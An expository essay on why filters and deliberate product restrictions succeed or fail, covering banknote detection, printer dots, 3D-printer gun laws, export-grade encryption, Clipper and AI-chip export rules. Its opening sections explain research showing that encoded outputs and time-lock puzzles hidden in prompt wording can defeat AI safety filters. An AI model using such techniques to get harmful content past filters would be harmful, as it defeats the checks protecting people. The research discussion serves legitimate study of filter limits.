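Some policies about truth are undecidable too. A theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 implies that no program can block every false statement of arithmetic and pass every true one. Amer and colleagues also prove that a policy against messages that lead a recipient to do harm is undecidable if the recipient carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person can do this, and they warn that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion".

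### Outputs that the recipient can decode

Encrypted bomb-making instructions are as dangerous as the originals to somebody who can decrypt them. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) therefore require a filter to block every encoded version of a forbidden text that the user knows how to decode. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and prove that a filter that checks only the output, without information about which codes the user knows, must block every output or none.

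Suppose "The cat is asleep" is permitted and the bomb instructions are forbidden. One possible code swaps these two texts and leaves all others unchanged. If the user has asked the model to use this code, "The cat is asleep" stands for the bomb instructions, so the filter has to block it. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text.

Unlike Rice's theorem, this result holds even if outputs have a maximum length. But the worst case may matter little, because a user who can turn "The cat is asleep" into bomb instructions must already have the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would need a code that works without such knowledge, such as ordinary encryption. Encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, so a filter could block gibberish, though it would also block some harmless outputs. They also say that the theorem does not cover a filter that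 reads the user's request along with the output.

### Filters much faster than the model

Reading the request may not help a filter that has too little time to understand it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

In a small example, the puzzle is to start with 3 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 1133. The solver gets 9, 81, 896, 652, 229, 323, 93, 718, 9 and finally 81. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know the prime factors of 1133, which are 11 and 103. Squaring ten times raises 3 to the power 1024, and a rule of arithmetic lets the maker replace 1024 with its remainder after division by (11 − 1) × (103 − 1) = 1020. That remainder is 4, and 3⁴ = 81.

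Nobody is known to have a practical way to find the factors when the primes are hundreds of digits long, so the solver has to do every squaring, perhaps billions of them. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits. The attacker then uses these digits to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. For example, if "big" and "large" are equally likely at some point, a 0 can select "big" and a 1 "large". The prompt looks like an ordinary harmless one, because random digits would have produced the same mixture of words.

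The model in the proof recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, or even detect that the prompt contains one.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers have good candidates but no proof. The construction also uses one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.
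- The filter has much less computing time than the model.
- The filter can't examine the model's internal parameters while it is working.
- Users send a great variety of harmless prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- The model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds in them.

Ball and colleagues call the model's behaviour "contrived and deliberately pathological", but they need only one such model to show that no fast filter works for every model. They also argue that weaknesses cryptographers once dismissed as artificial later led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016.

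The result is most relevant to a regulator who has to filter a model that somebody else built and won't let anyone inspect. A company that trained its own model has more ways to find out whether the model follows instructions hidden in puzzles. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability. That goes well beyond the theorem, which doesn't show that a filter that uses little computation would fail on the models people actually use.

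Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem for filters that read the model's output, even if the filter is slower than the model. It applies when judging whether an output is harmful would take far longer than the filter can run. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise.

### Errors can still be rare

A filter can make infinitely many errors and still have a low error rate, because there are infinitely many possible texts and people will see very few of them. Suppose 50,000 answers make up 99.9 percent of everything a customer-service model writes. Staff check each answer, and the filter passes the approved ones and blocks all other texts, so it never passes a forbidden output. It wrongly blocks infinitely many permitted texts, but these make up at most 0.1 percent of what the model writes.

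Amer and colleagues prove that such a list exists for any policy and any error rate above zero, if the mixture of outputs stays the same. They do not prove that the list is short or that anybody can compile it. For a model that answers questions on every subject, it would be far too long to check.

An attacker can also change the mixture by seeking out the filter's mistakes. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 20 percent of the time, and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $20 per use, no matter how rarely the filter makes mistakes for everyone else. Amer and colleagues therefore suggest that a rule against outputs with a certain meaning or effect should specify what error rate it tolerates, for what kind of use and against what attacker.

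### Finite lists and short outputs

A perfect filter for a list of banned phrases is easy to write because it only has to compare letters. AOL's filter was perfect in this sense when it kept out people from Scunthorpe, because it correctly found a banned word inside the town's name. The mistake was in the rule, which banned the word even when it was part of another word.

Perfect filters also exist for any policy if outputs have a maximum length. Suppose a display can show at most two characters, each of them A, B or C. It has 13 possible outputs, including a blank screen, so a table that correctly marks each one as allowed or forbidden is a perfect filter. For an undecidable policy, however, no single method can fill in the table correctly for every maximum length.

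The table also grows quickly with the length of the texts. For texts of up to 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and a space, the number of entries has 1,432 digits. Nobody could store such a table, although a much shorter test might be enough for a particular policy.

Evans makes a similar point about the halting problem. A real computer has limited memory, so a program that runs for long enough without outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself for ever. In theory, an observer can therefore always find out whether it stops. But a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with 39,457 digits. The impossibility proofs don't strictly apply to real machines, but the method that gets around them would take too long to be practical.

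### Monitoring what a program does

A monitor watches a program as it runs and can stop each action before it happens. A filter that reads the program about odd numbers must predict whether the search will end, whereas a monitor can let the search run and intervene only if the program tries to delete a file. It stops every deletion and never interferes with a program that deletes nothing.

Amer and colleagues prove that this kind of monitor is exact if somebody can list the harmful actions in advance, and if the monitor sees every action and can stop it. It doesn't need to solve the halting problem because it doesn't have to predict anything.

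Monitoring is harder when the harm is in the content of a message. Suppose a program writes an email and tries to send it. Sending email is normally harmless, so the monitor has to determine whether this email contains, say, working malware, which is the same undecidable problem a filter has to solve.

Viruses raise a related problem, because they use the same services as legitimate programs. Cohen gave the example of a compiler, which translates programs into a form the processor can run. A compiler that produces a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, so a monitor that stopped every virus would also stop some ordinary programming work.

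### Which part of Doctorow's thesis is a theorem

Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. If people dislike those programs for what they do, Rice's theorem supports the stronger claim that no checker can examine every program and identify the disliked ones without error. A list of banned programs helps little, because programmers can write the same behaviour in endlessly many ways. Cohen also proved that no method can always determine whether two variants of a program behave alike.

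But a manufacturer doesn't have to allow every harmless program. The Xbox One ran only software with an accepted signature or, in developer mode, the owner's own apps within Microsoft's limits. A signature check can keep out all unapproved programs, including infinitely many harmless ones. The theorem of Amer and colleagues predicts this overblocking, but it doesn't imply that the lock will fail.

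A manufacturer can also allow every program but block particular actions. A Wi-Fi router with a separate control on its radio could run any firmware its owner chose and still never transmit on a forbidden channel. The control would be an exact monitor, as long as the owner couldn't remove or bypass it.

These theorems don't establish whether owners can remove such controls, which depends on engineering. The PlayStation 3 had to check whether a program carried a valid signature, which is easy to decide, but its lock failed because Sony reused a number that was supposed to be random. Doctorow's claim that bans will be "wholly ineffective" is an observation about engineering rather than a theorem.

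## Printers and copiers that refuse banknotes and guns

A filter is much easier to build if the people who want it can mark what it has to find. Central banks can do this because they design the notes, and colour photocopiers have recognised such a mark for more than twenty years. New York and California have now passed laws that may require 3D printers to recognise guns, which carry no such mark.

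### Five small circles

Banknote designers used to rely on fine patterns that came out visibly wrong in a low-resolution copy. Better copiers reproduced the patterns accurately. Cheap home and office machines could then make passable forgeries, and the number of small counterfeiting operations grew, according to Murdoch's *Software detection of banknote images* (2006).

From about 1996, many countries' notes also carried a pattern of small circles, and copier makers added a feature that searched for it without telling the public. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, discovered the pattern in early 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox copier that would not copy banknotes. He named it the EURion constellation, after the euro and Orion.

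*The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) describes the pattern as five circles, each 1 mm wide, usually yellow but often green or orange. A colour copier measures red, green and blue light separately. Yellow ink absorbs blue light, so circles that people hardly notice look dark in the blue measurement. The copier can find them with a matched filter, which slides a template across the image and gives a high score wherever the two are similar. It then checks whether five of the circles have the right arrangement.

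A copier can recognise the mark on a banknote by measuring the distances between its circles. Suppose a simpler mark had three circles with centres 3, 4 and 5 mm apart. Turning the note doesn't change these distances, so the copier can find the mark at any angle. A page full of dots will rarely have three in exactly this arrangement, and a chance match is even less likely with five circles, which give ten distances to check.

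A mailing-list message from 2004, *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, reports that the mark alone, five circles on an otherwise blank sheet, made a copier indicate currency. The copier therefore doesn't need to recognise the design of a pound or euro note, and a central bank can protect a new note by printing the circles on it, without updating any copiers.

### Detection in image software

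People at home were more likely to use a scanner, an image editor and an inkjet printer. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which central banks set up in 2000, had the watermarking company Digimarc write detection code for these products. By 2004 the code was in Adobe Photoshop and Jasc's Paint Shop Pro, which showed an error message when a user tried to open a picture of a banknote.

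Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, tested the code with automatically generated images and found that it did not identify notes by the circles. A picture of part of a £10 note opened normally although it contained all the circles then known on that note. When the picture was one column of pixels wider, the software blocked it, even after the circles were blanked out. A small square from a £20 note could trigger the code, even after some compression, blurring or rotation.

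Adobe and Jasc said they had no access to the source code or the details of the method. Murdoch inferred that the method uses a series of tests, because obvious banknotes and obvious non-banknotes got a quick result, while borderline pictures took a few seconds longer.

Murdoch never managed to produce a false positive, and thought the designers preferred missing some banknotes to blocking other pictures. Adobe said it had rejected earlier versions because they blocked too many other pictures. Software makers could choose whether to include the filter, so the central banks had to offer one that would not annoy paying customers.

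The banknote filter has probably succeeded as a barrier to casual forgery, though nobody outside the central banks seems to have measured how many forgeries it prevents. An office worker who puts a banknote on a colour copier usually gets nothing usable, and hardly anybody has a legitimate reason to mind. But a professional with a printing press doesn't need a copier, software makers can leave out the detection code, and Murdoch thought a skilled person could probably disable it.

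### Yellow dots

Many colour laser printers and copiers also leave a trace that can help investigators find the machine that printed a forgery. Xerox and Canon developed the method in the mid-1980s to calm fears that people would use colour copiers to counterfeit money, but the public learned of it only in 2004.

The machine prints a pattern of yellow dots on each page. The dots are invisible to the naked eye and encode the manufacturer, the printer's serial number, and the date and time of printing, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). Dots can represent numbers in binary. For example, if the four positions in a column are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1, dots in the first and last positions make nine, which could stand for nine o'clock.

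Richter, Escher and colleagues examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers for *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (2018). According to Sophos News (2018), they found four dot formats and wrote software that can read or mask the dots.

The dots don't stop anyone from printing, and they appear on letters and leaflets as well as forged money. In 2017 a news site published a classified American document leaked by Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor. Dots on the document showed when it was printed and on which printer. Sophos News says they may have been one of many clues that led to Winner's arrest.

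A 2014 paper by Embar, McHough and Wesselman, quoted in Schneier's *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*, found no law requiring manufacturers to track users in this way. As with the detection code in Photoshop, governments got a fairly small number of companies to do what they wanted without passing a law.

### New York's law

New York's legislature put a mandate for 3D printers into a budget bill that became law on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). Under New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), a printer must not start a job until a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" has examined the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The definition of a printer includes computer-controlled milling machines, which cut objects out of solid material.

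The law leaves the technical requirements to later steps:

1. Within 90 days of the law taking effect, state agencies and the state university convene a working group, with experts in 3D printing, AI, digital security, gun regulation and other subjects.
2. Within a year, the group recommends minimum standards, including safeguards against circumvention.
3. Within another nine months, the state issues rules.
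4. One year after that, selling a printer without the filter becomes illegal.

If each step takes all the time allowed, the sales ban will begin in about mid-2029. But if the group finds that the filter is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to write any rules until the group changes its mind.

The state may also build a library of gun blueprints, including scans of guns that police have seized. Printer makers and software companies could use it to develop filters, but could not publish its contents.

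The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) sets out the sales ban. The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales, and anyone harmed by such a sale can sue. A "gun industry member", a term from another New York law, also faces a penalty of $5,000 per printer. Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences may buy unfiltered printers if the attorney general approves the purchase.

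An early draft would also have required sellers to hand over every printer in person and made it a felony to share certain gun files. Legislators dropped the in-person rule and reduced the file offences to misdemeanours, EFF reported in July.

### California's conditional ban

California's bill, AB 2047, was at first stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the June 2026 version, which would have banned the sale of printers without a filter from 1 December 2029. Manufacturers would have had to test the filter on each model and certify that it worked. Disabling a filter to make guns would have been a crime. The state would have set acceptable rates for both kinds of error, but could not have required filters to catch everything.

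Over the summer, legislators removed the fixed dates, the duty to certify and the new crime from the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 26 September as part of a package of gun laws (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026).

Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the sales ban depends on ASTM International, a private standards organisation. From July 2027 at the latest, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for gun-blocking technology that shows the technology is feasible. If it has, the department has two years to write rules, and the ban starts a year after it publishes them. If ASTM has published no such standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never start. If the department takes its full two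 years, the ban could start in mid-2030 if ASTM publishes quickly, or in mid-2032 if it only just meets the deadline.

Kerry Stevenson, founder of the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, expects the last outcome. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) argues that ASTM will never issue a standard because reliable detection is impossible. That may be too confident, since the law does not say how reliable a feasible filter has to be, and a standard could require filters only to catch well-known designs.

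Lawmakers in Washington State proposed a similar rule before New York did, according to Fabbaloo's *New York Proposal to Regulate 3D Printers Could Disrupt Manufacturing*. Stevenson wrote in October that other states were considering one. Printers in New York and California do not yet have to contain a gun filter.

### What the printer can see

A common type of 3D printer works rather like a glue gun that a computer moves. It builds an object in layers, following instructions such as "move from A to B while pushing out plastic". A program called a slicer, usually on the owner's PC, calculates these movements from a 3D design. In an example from EFF, the slicer produced 173,490 lines of instructions for a simple rectangular part with a few holes, and none of the movements identifies the object.

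A filter in the printer would have to reconstruct the shape from the movements. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a print job is normally a finite list of movements. But EFF says the computers inside many printers are far too weak to do it. The manufacturer could instead send every job to a server for checking, but this would be slower and would reveal customers' designs. Or it could put the filter in its own slicer and have the printer accept only files that this slicer has signed.

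EFF expects many companies to require signed files, which would prevent owners from using another company's slicer. A filter meant to block guns would then also restrict which software owners can use. The restriction might also be weak, because a slicer running on the owner's PC would need its signing key there, where the owner could get at it. The key that signs firmware, by contrast, stays with the manufacturer.

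Recognising a gun part by its shape is the harder problem. A filter could compare each object with a library of gun parts and block anything similar. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, a company that sells this kind of search, told the Associated Press that the technology "is mature, it's deployed". In Lieb's *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (2026), Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compares the idea to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photo. But people can try to evade the filter by altering a gun part, dividing it into pieces, or printing it unfinished and completing it by hand.

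Suppose a filter describes each object by three measurements and blocks anything within 5 percent of a listed part on all three. A designer who makes the part 6 percent longer gets past it. Widening the tolerance to 20 percent catches this version, but the range of blocked shapes becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as large. With ten measurements, it becomes about a million times as large. Wrongful blocks would also rise, though not by the same factor, because harmless objects are not spread evenly over that range.

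Many common objects resemble gun parts. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told the Associated Press that some pipes look like gun parts, and that an S-shaped wall hook can resemble a part for converting a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Some toys and film props are meant to look like guns. Because few print jobs are for gun parts, most of the jobs a filter blocks might be harmless, even if its false-positive rate is low.

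A less ambitious filter would look only for the most widely shared blueprints and close copies. It would make fewer mistakes and would stop a beginner who downloads a popular file. But once an expert publishes an altered design that gets past the filter, beginners can download that instead, until somebody adds it to the library and printers receive the update.

### The case for trying

American police forces and other agencies are recovering more privately made guns. They recovered and submitted about 1,600 to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, Lieb reports. The federal figures don't show how many came from 3D printers. Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored California's bill, found that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000 percent between 2020 and 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Such a large percentage rise suggests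 that the starting number was small.

People can print a gun without the background check that a licensed dealer would carry out, so printing appeals to those who would fail one. Everytown's Samuel Levy called 3D printing "the new frontier of the fight against ghost guns", meaning guns without serial numbers. Dealers also turn away children. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, told ABC7 that young people in some of his cases had been watching gun-based video games on YouTube, which then showed them how to build a 3D-printed gun.

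Such users are the best argument for the filter, because many of them could not alter a design. Farrar's Syracuse Law Review article, *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes supporters as betting that friction will discourage most would-be makers. Volckmann's work on Denuvo showed that friction can be valuable, but a game publisher needs it for only about twelve weeks, while a gun filter has to keep working for as long as people want to print guns.

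### Objections

The Association of 3D Printing supports both states' measures, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work". He called the legislation more of a political statement and expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere. Other companies oppose the idea outright. Adafruit, which makes electronics for hobbyists, warned that New York's original proposal would burden schools, libraries, hospitals and small businesses (Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful*).

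EFF worries most about what manufacturers could do with the lock. A company whose printers accept only its own slicer could also require its own plastic, and customers might be unable to use their printers if the company closed. Copyright and trademark owners could ask for their designs to be blocked too, which might stop people from printing repair parts. Farrar reports a fear that states would add political objects to the list, such as the 3D-printed whistles people have used at protests against immigration raids.

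Gun-rights groups object to the aim as well as the method. John Commerford of the National Rifle Association (NRA) calls home-made guns an American tradition and says the measures restrict only people who follow the law. *Gun groups sue over NY law* (Vielkind, 2026) reports that the NRA and other groups sued New York in August, but over a separate provision on pistols that are easy to convert into machine guns.

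EFF also argues that nearly all gun violence involves commercial firearms. If so, even a perfect filter would reduce gun violence only slightly for now, though it could matter more if printed guns keep spreading.

### Marked notes and unmarked guns

Bragg defended New York's law by comparing it to the banknote filter. Commercial printers don't print American currency, he said, and 3D printers would be "limited in the same way" (ABC7 New York, *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns*, 2026). The two cases differ in almost every respect that affects whether a filter works.

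| | Banknotes | Guns |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter looks for | a mark or pattern chosen in advance | any shape that could work as a gun or an illegal part |
| What the user can change | little, because a forgery must look genuine | a lot, because a gun only has to work |
| Who makes the machines | a limited number of companies | many companies, and people who build their own |
| Firmware | mostly closed | often open source |
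| Demand | weak, and almost entirely criminal | stronger, and partly lawful |

The most important difference between blocking banknotes and blocking guns is that a forger who alters a note's appearance enough to escape detection risks making a worse forgery, while someone who alters the outside of a gun part may lose nothing. EFF similarly says that firearms "aren't a highly specific design like paper currency". Central banks can also redesign their notes to make them easier for the filter to detect, whereas people who design printable guns want the filter to fail.

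A small number of companies can agree on a filter privately, as copier makers did. The number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, according to the Association of 3D Printing, and some cost only a few hundred dollars. EFF points out that people can build their own from widely available parts, so a ban on selling finished printers would not stop them.

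If a printer's firmware is open source, its owner can delete a filter from it. The June version of California's bill allowed designs compatible with open-source software, but only if they were as hard to defeat as closed ones. To comply, manufacturers would probably have had to lock the firmware, as TP-Link did with its routers.

The hardest difference to overcome may be the demand for ways around the filter. Few law-abiding people would help a forger copy banknotes. But only seventeen states ban 3D-printed guns or require serial numbers on them, so hobbyists in much of the country can legally design and print guns and discuss their work in public. They would have their own reasons to get past a filter, and criminals could use whatever they published, much as Linux users and pirates shared discoveries about the first Xbox.

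## Products made weaker on purpose: encryption, supercomputers and graphics cards

A filter that blocks 3D-printed guns has to recognise what the printer is making. A government can avoid that problem by limiting a product's performance, whatever its owner does with it. The United States has done this to encryption software, supercomputers and AI chips that it did not want rivals to have. In 2021 the chip maker Nvidia did something similar to its own graphics cards for commercial reasons.

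### Encryption with short keys

For much of the 1990s, American law treated encryption as a weapon. Anyone could sell strong encryption inside the country, but exporting it required a licence under the same rules as rocket launchers, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). Even putting a free encryption program on the internet required a licence. Companies could get permission much more easily if their products used keys of no more than 40 bits, a limit that also influenced the encryption on DVDs. Netscape therefore offered two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everybody else.

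In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found the key to a test message from the foreign version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations. The rules could also be avoided legally. The source code of PGP, an email encryption program, left the United States as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers.

Lotus, which made the office program Notes, negotiated a compromise in 1996. Its foreign customers got 64-bit keys, but the program attached 24 of those bits to each message in a form that only the American government could read. The government had to guess only the other 40 bits, while everyone else had to guess all 64, which took about 17 million (2^24) times as much work.

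The United States relaxed its export rules in 2000, but the weak encryption stayed in use. A browser and a website agree on an encryption method at the start of each secure connection, and the standard for these connections included "export" methods for foreign software. One of these methods limited RSA keys to 512 bits. An RSA key is secure only if nobody can find the prime factors of a large number, and researchers first factored a 512-bit number of this kind in 1999.

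Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, describe an attack called FREAK, which they had made public in 2015. It works like this:

1. A browser asks a website for strong encryption.
2. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to ask for export encryption.
3. The website sends a 512-bit key, signed with its permanent key.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the short key although it never asked for one.
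5. The attacker factors the key and takes over the connection.

Factoring a key took hours on rented computers, but many servers reused the same short key for days. More than a quarter of secure web servers still supported the export method, and most of the popular browsers had the bug.

Logjam, another attack from 2015, exploited a flaw in the standard itself. It targeted Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which the browser and the website agree on a secret number using a prime that anyone can see. Suppose the prime is 11, and both sides calculate powers of 2, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The browser chooses the secret 3 and sends 2³ = 8. The website chooses the secret 4 and sends 5, the remainder from 2⁴ = 16. The browser then calculates 5³ = 125, the website calculates 8⁴ = 4,096, and both get the remainder 4, which is their shared secret.

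An eavesdropper sees only the 8 and the 5. But anyone who has written out the powers of 2 modulo 11 (2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1) can see that 8 is the third, so the browser's secret is 3. They can use the same list to break every connection that uses the prime 11.

The best known method for breaking export-grade Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which used 512-bit primes, does most of its computation on the prime alone, so the results can be reused against every connection that shares that prime. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, report that this preparation took a week for each prime, after which they could break a connection in about 70 seconds. Of the secure sites among the million most popular, 8.4 percent still allowed the export method, and 92 percent of those used one of two primes.

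Only an attacker positioned on the network between browser and website could use either attack. Browser makers soon fixed the bug and stopped accepting such short keys. But software makers had kept the old methods for compatibility, so rules meant to keep foreigners' encryption weak had also put Americans' connections at risk, fifteen years after the government relaxed those rules.

### The Clipper chip

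In April 1993 the American government offered companies strong encryption that they could export freely, as long as the government could read the messages. AT&T had announced a device that encrypted telephone calls, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. They persuaded the company to switch to Clipper, a chip designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), and agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices at more than $1,000 each.

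Every Clipper chip had its own secret key, and two federal agencies were each to hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of 128 bits with three parts:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits);
- the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key (80 bits);
- a checksum, a number calculated partly from the call's key, which let the other chip check the block (16 bits).

The chip encrypted the whole block with another key, which all Clipper chips shared. Police who recorded the call could decrypt the block, read the serial number, get the two halves of the chip's key from the agencies and recover the key for the call. To stop people from omitting the block, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid block.

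The receiving chip's check of the block was weak because the chip did not have the sender's own key, so it could not verify that the 80-bit part contained the key for the call. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a block of random digits had one chance in 65,536 of passing.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested this on a prototype encryption card that the NSA had given him. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), he reports that the card took 38 milliseconds to test each random block. At that speed, 65,536 trials take about 42 minutes. The receiver would then accept the block, but police who decrypted it would find only random numbers. Sixty cards working together would take less than 45 seconds.

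Blaze acknowledged that 42 minutes was too long to wait for a telephone call to connect, though it might be acceptable for email or stored files. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had issued Clipper's specification as a federal standard, answered that the design still met its basic objective. NIST (1994) described that objective as secure communication that police could lawfully tap. The reply was reasonable for telephone calls, but Blaze had also shown that two people who both wanted to avoid wiretaps could use the cipher without sending the block.

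A longer checksum could have stopped the random search. At 38 milliseconds a trial, one card would have needed about five years to search 32 bits, and 60 cards about a month. For 64 bits, one card would have needed some 22 billion years. But the block had no spare room, and lengthening it would probably have meant redesigning the chips and the products that used them.

AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the Clipper chip. Blaze later wrote that the scheme would probably have failed even with a sound checksum. Software was becoming able to encrypt data at almost no cost, while Clipper required a special chip. A database of everybody's keys would also have been a tempting target for spies, and criminals had no reason to choose a system that the government had said it could read.

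The government tried several successors and gave up by the end of the decade, when it relaxed the export rules that had been its main leverage. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) formally remained a standard until October 2015. According to the Federal Register, NIST received only one comment on its proposal to withdraw the standard, and that comment supported withdrawal.

Blaze looked back at what police had lost to encryption. The latest federal wiretap report at the time, from 2011, listed 3,194 cases. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them, and it never kept them from the evidence. They could often get the unencrypted data from a computer at one end of the conversation. Encrypted messaging was still rare on phones then, so these figures are weak evidence about wiretaps today.

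### Supercomputers and games consoles

Governments also restricted exports of fast computers, which can help to design nuclear weapons and break codes. In the 1990s the United States measured them in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. American companies could sell a computer below a certain speed to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without an individual licence. Presidents Clinton and Bush kept raising the limit:

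| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Rules of January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years because ordinary machines kept reaching it. The most embarrassment came from a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS, above which companies had to notify the government before selling to about fifty countries. Clinton announced an increase in July 1999, but Congress had six months to review it. That autumn Apple's new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, exceeded the old limit. Apple made a television advertisement showing the machine surrounded by tanks.

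In April 2000 Japan's trade ministry put export controls on Sony's PlayStation 2, a month after it went on sale. Officials thought its fast graphics processing might help guide a missile. Travellers needed permission to take more than 50,000 yen worth of consoles out of Japan. A PlayStation 2 cost 39,800 yen, so they could take one without permission but not two. Sony still launched the console in America and Europe before the end of the year.

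Game consoles could do serious computing. In 2003 an American supercomputing centre linked about 70 PlayStation 2s running Linux into a cluster, and in 2010 the US Air Force built one from more than 1,700 PlayStation 3s. Clusters were the main reason limits on single machines worked badly, because a buyer who can't get one fast machine can often connect several slower ones. Congress's auditors concluded in December 2000 that the export controls were ineffective, partly for this reason.

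### The AI chip rules

In October 2022 the United States applied a similar limit to chips for training AI models. The new category of controlled chips took effect on 21 October, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. A chip fell into it if it met two conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, was at least 4,800.
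- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by measuring speed on numbers of a different length. Nvidia's A100 carries out 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 4,992 either way (312 × 16 or 624 × 8).

The A100 also exchanged data at exactly 600 GB/s, so it needed a licence for China. Within weeks Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. It did not meet the second condition, so the rule did not cover it. In 2023 Nvidia did the same with the much faster H100, cutting its connection speed from 900 to 400 GB/s and naming the new version the H800.

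| Chip | Speed × bit length | Connection in GB/s | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | controlled | controlled |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | not controlled | controlled |
| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 900 | controlled | controlled |
| H800 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 400 | not controlled | controlled |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 | not controlled | not controlled |

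The connection matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But a slower connection may not slow training much. If a chip calculates for ten seconds and then exchanges 1,200 gigabytes, the exchange takes two seconds at 600 GB/s and three at 400 GB/s, so each round lasts 13 seconds instead of 12. If the chip can calculate and exchange data at the same time, the slower connection adds no time.

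The Chinese company DeepSeek described doing much of this with H800s. It reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them in less than two months. Its engineers scheduled the work so that the chips exchanged data while they calculated, and limited how many machines each piece of text was sent to. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip and excluding earlier research and experiments.

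DeepSeek had to use engineering effort and some computing power to compensate for the slower connection, but it still built a strong model. The controls may still have limited the company. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

By then the United States had changed the rule. The new version took effect in November 2023, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) reports that officials presented it as closing loopholes. The new rule dropped the condition about connections, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. It also covered most chips that scored between 2,400 and 4,800, and some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their size. Without that last provision, a manufacturer could have divided a powerful chip into several small ones that each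 passed.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Its score of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold. With about 814 square millimetres of silicon, it has about 2.9 points per square millimetre, below the limit of 3.2 for a chip with its score. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the calculating speed of one H100. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100, and a chip generating a model's answers spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. The H20 was therefore much better at running models than a buyer would expect from its score.

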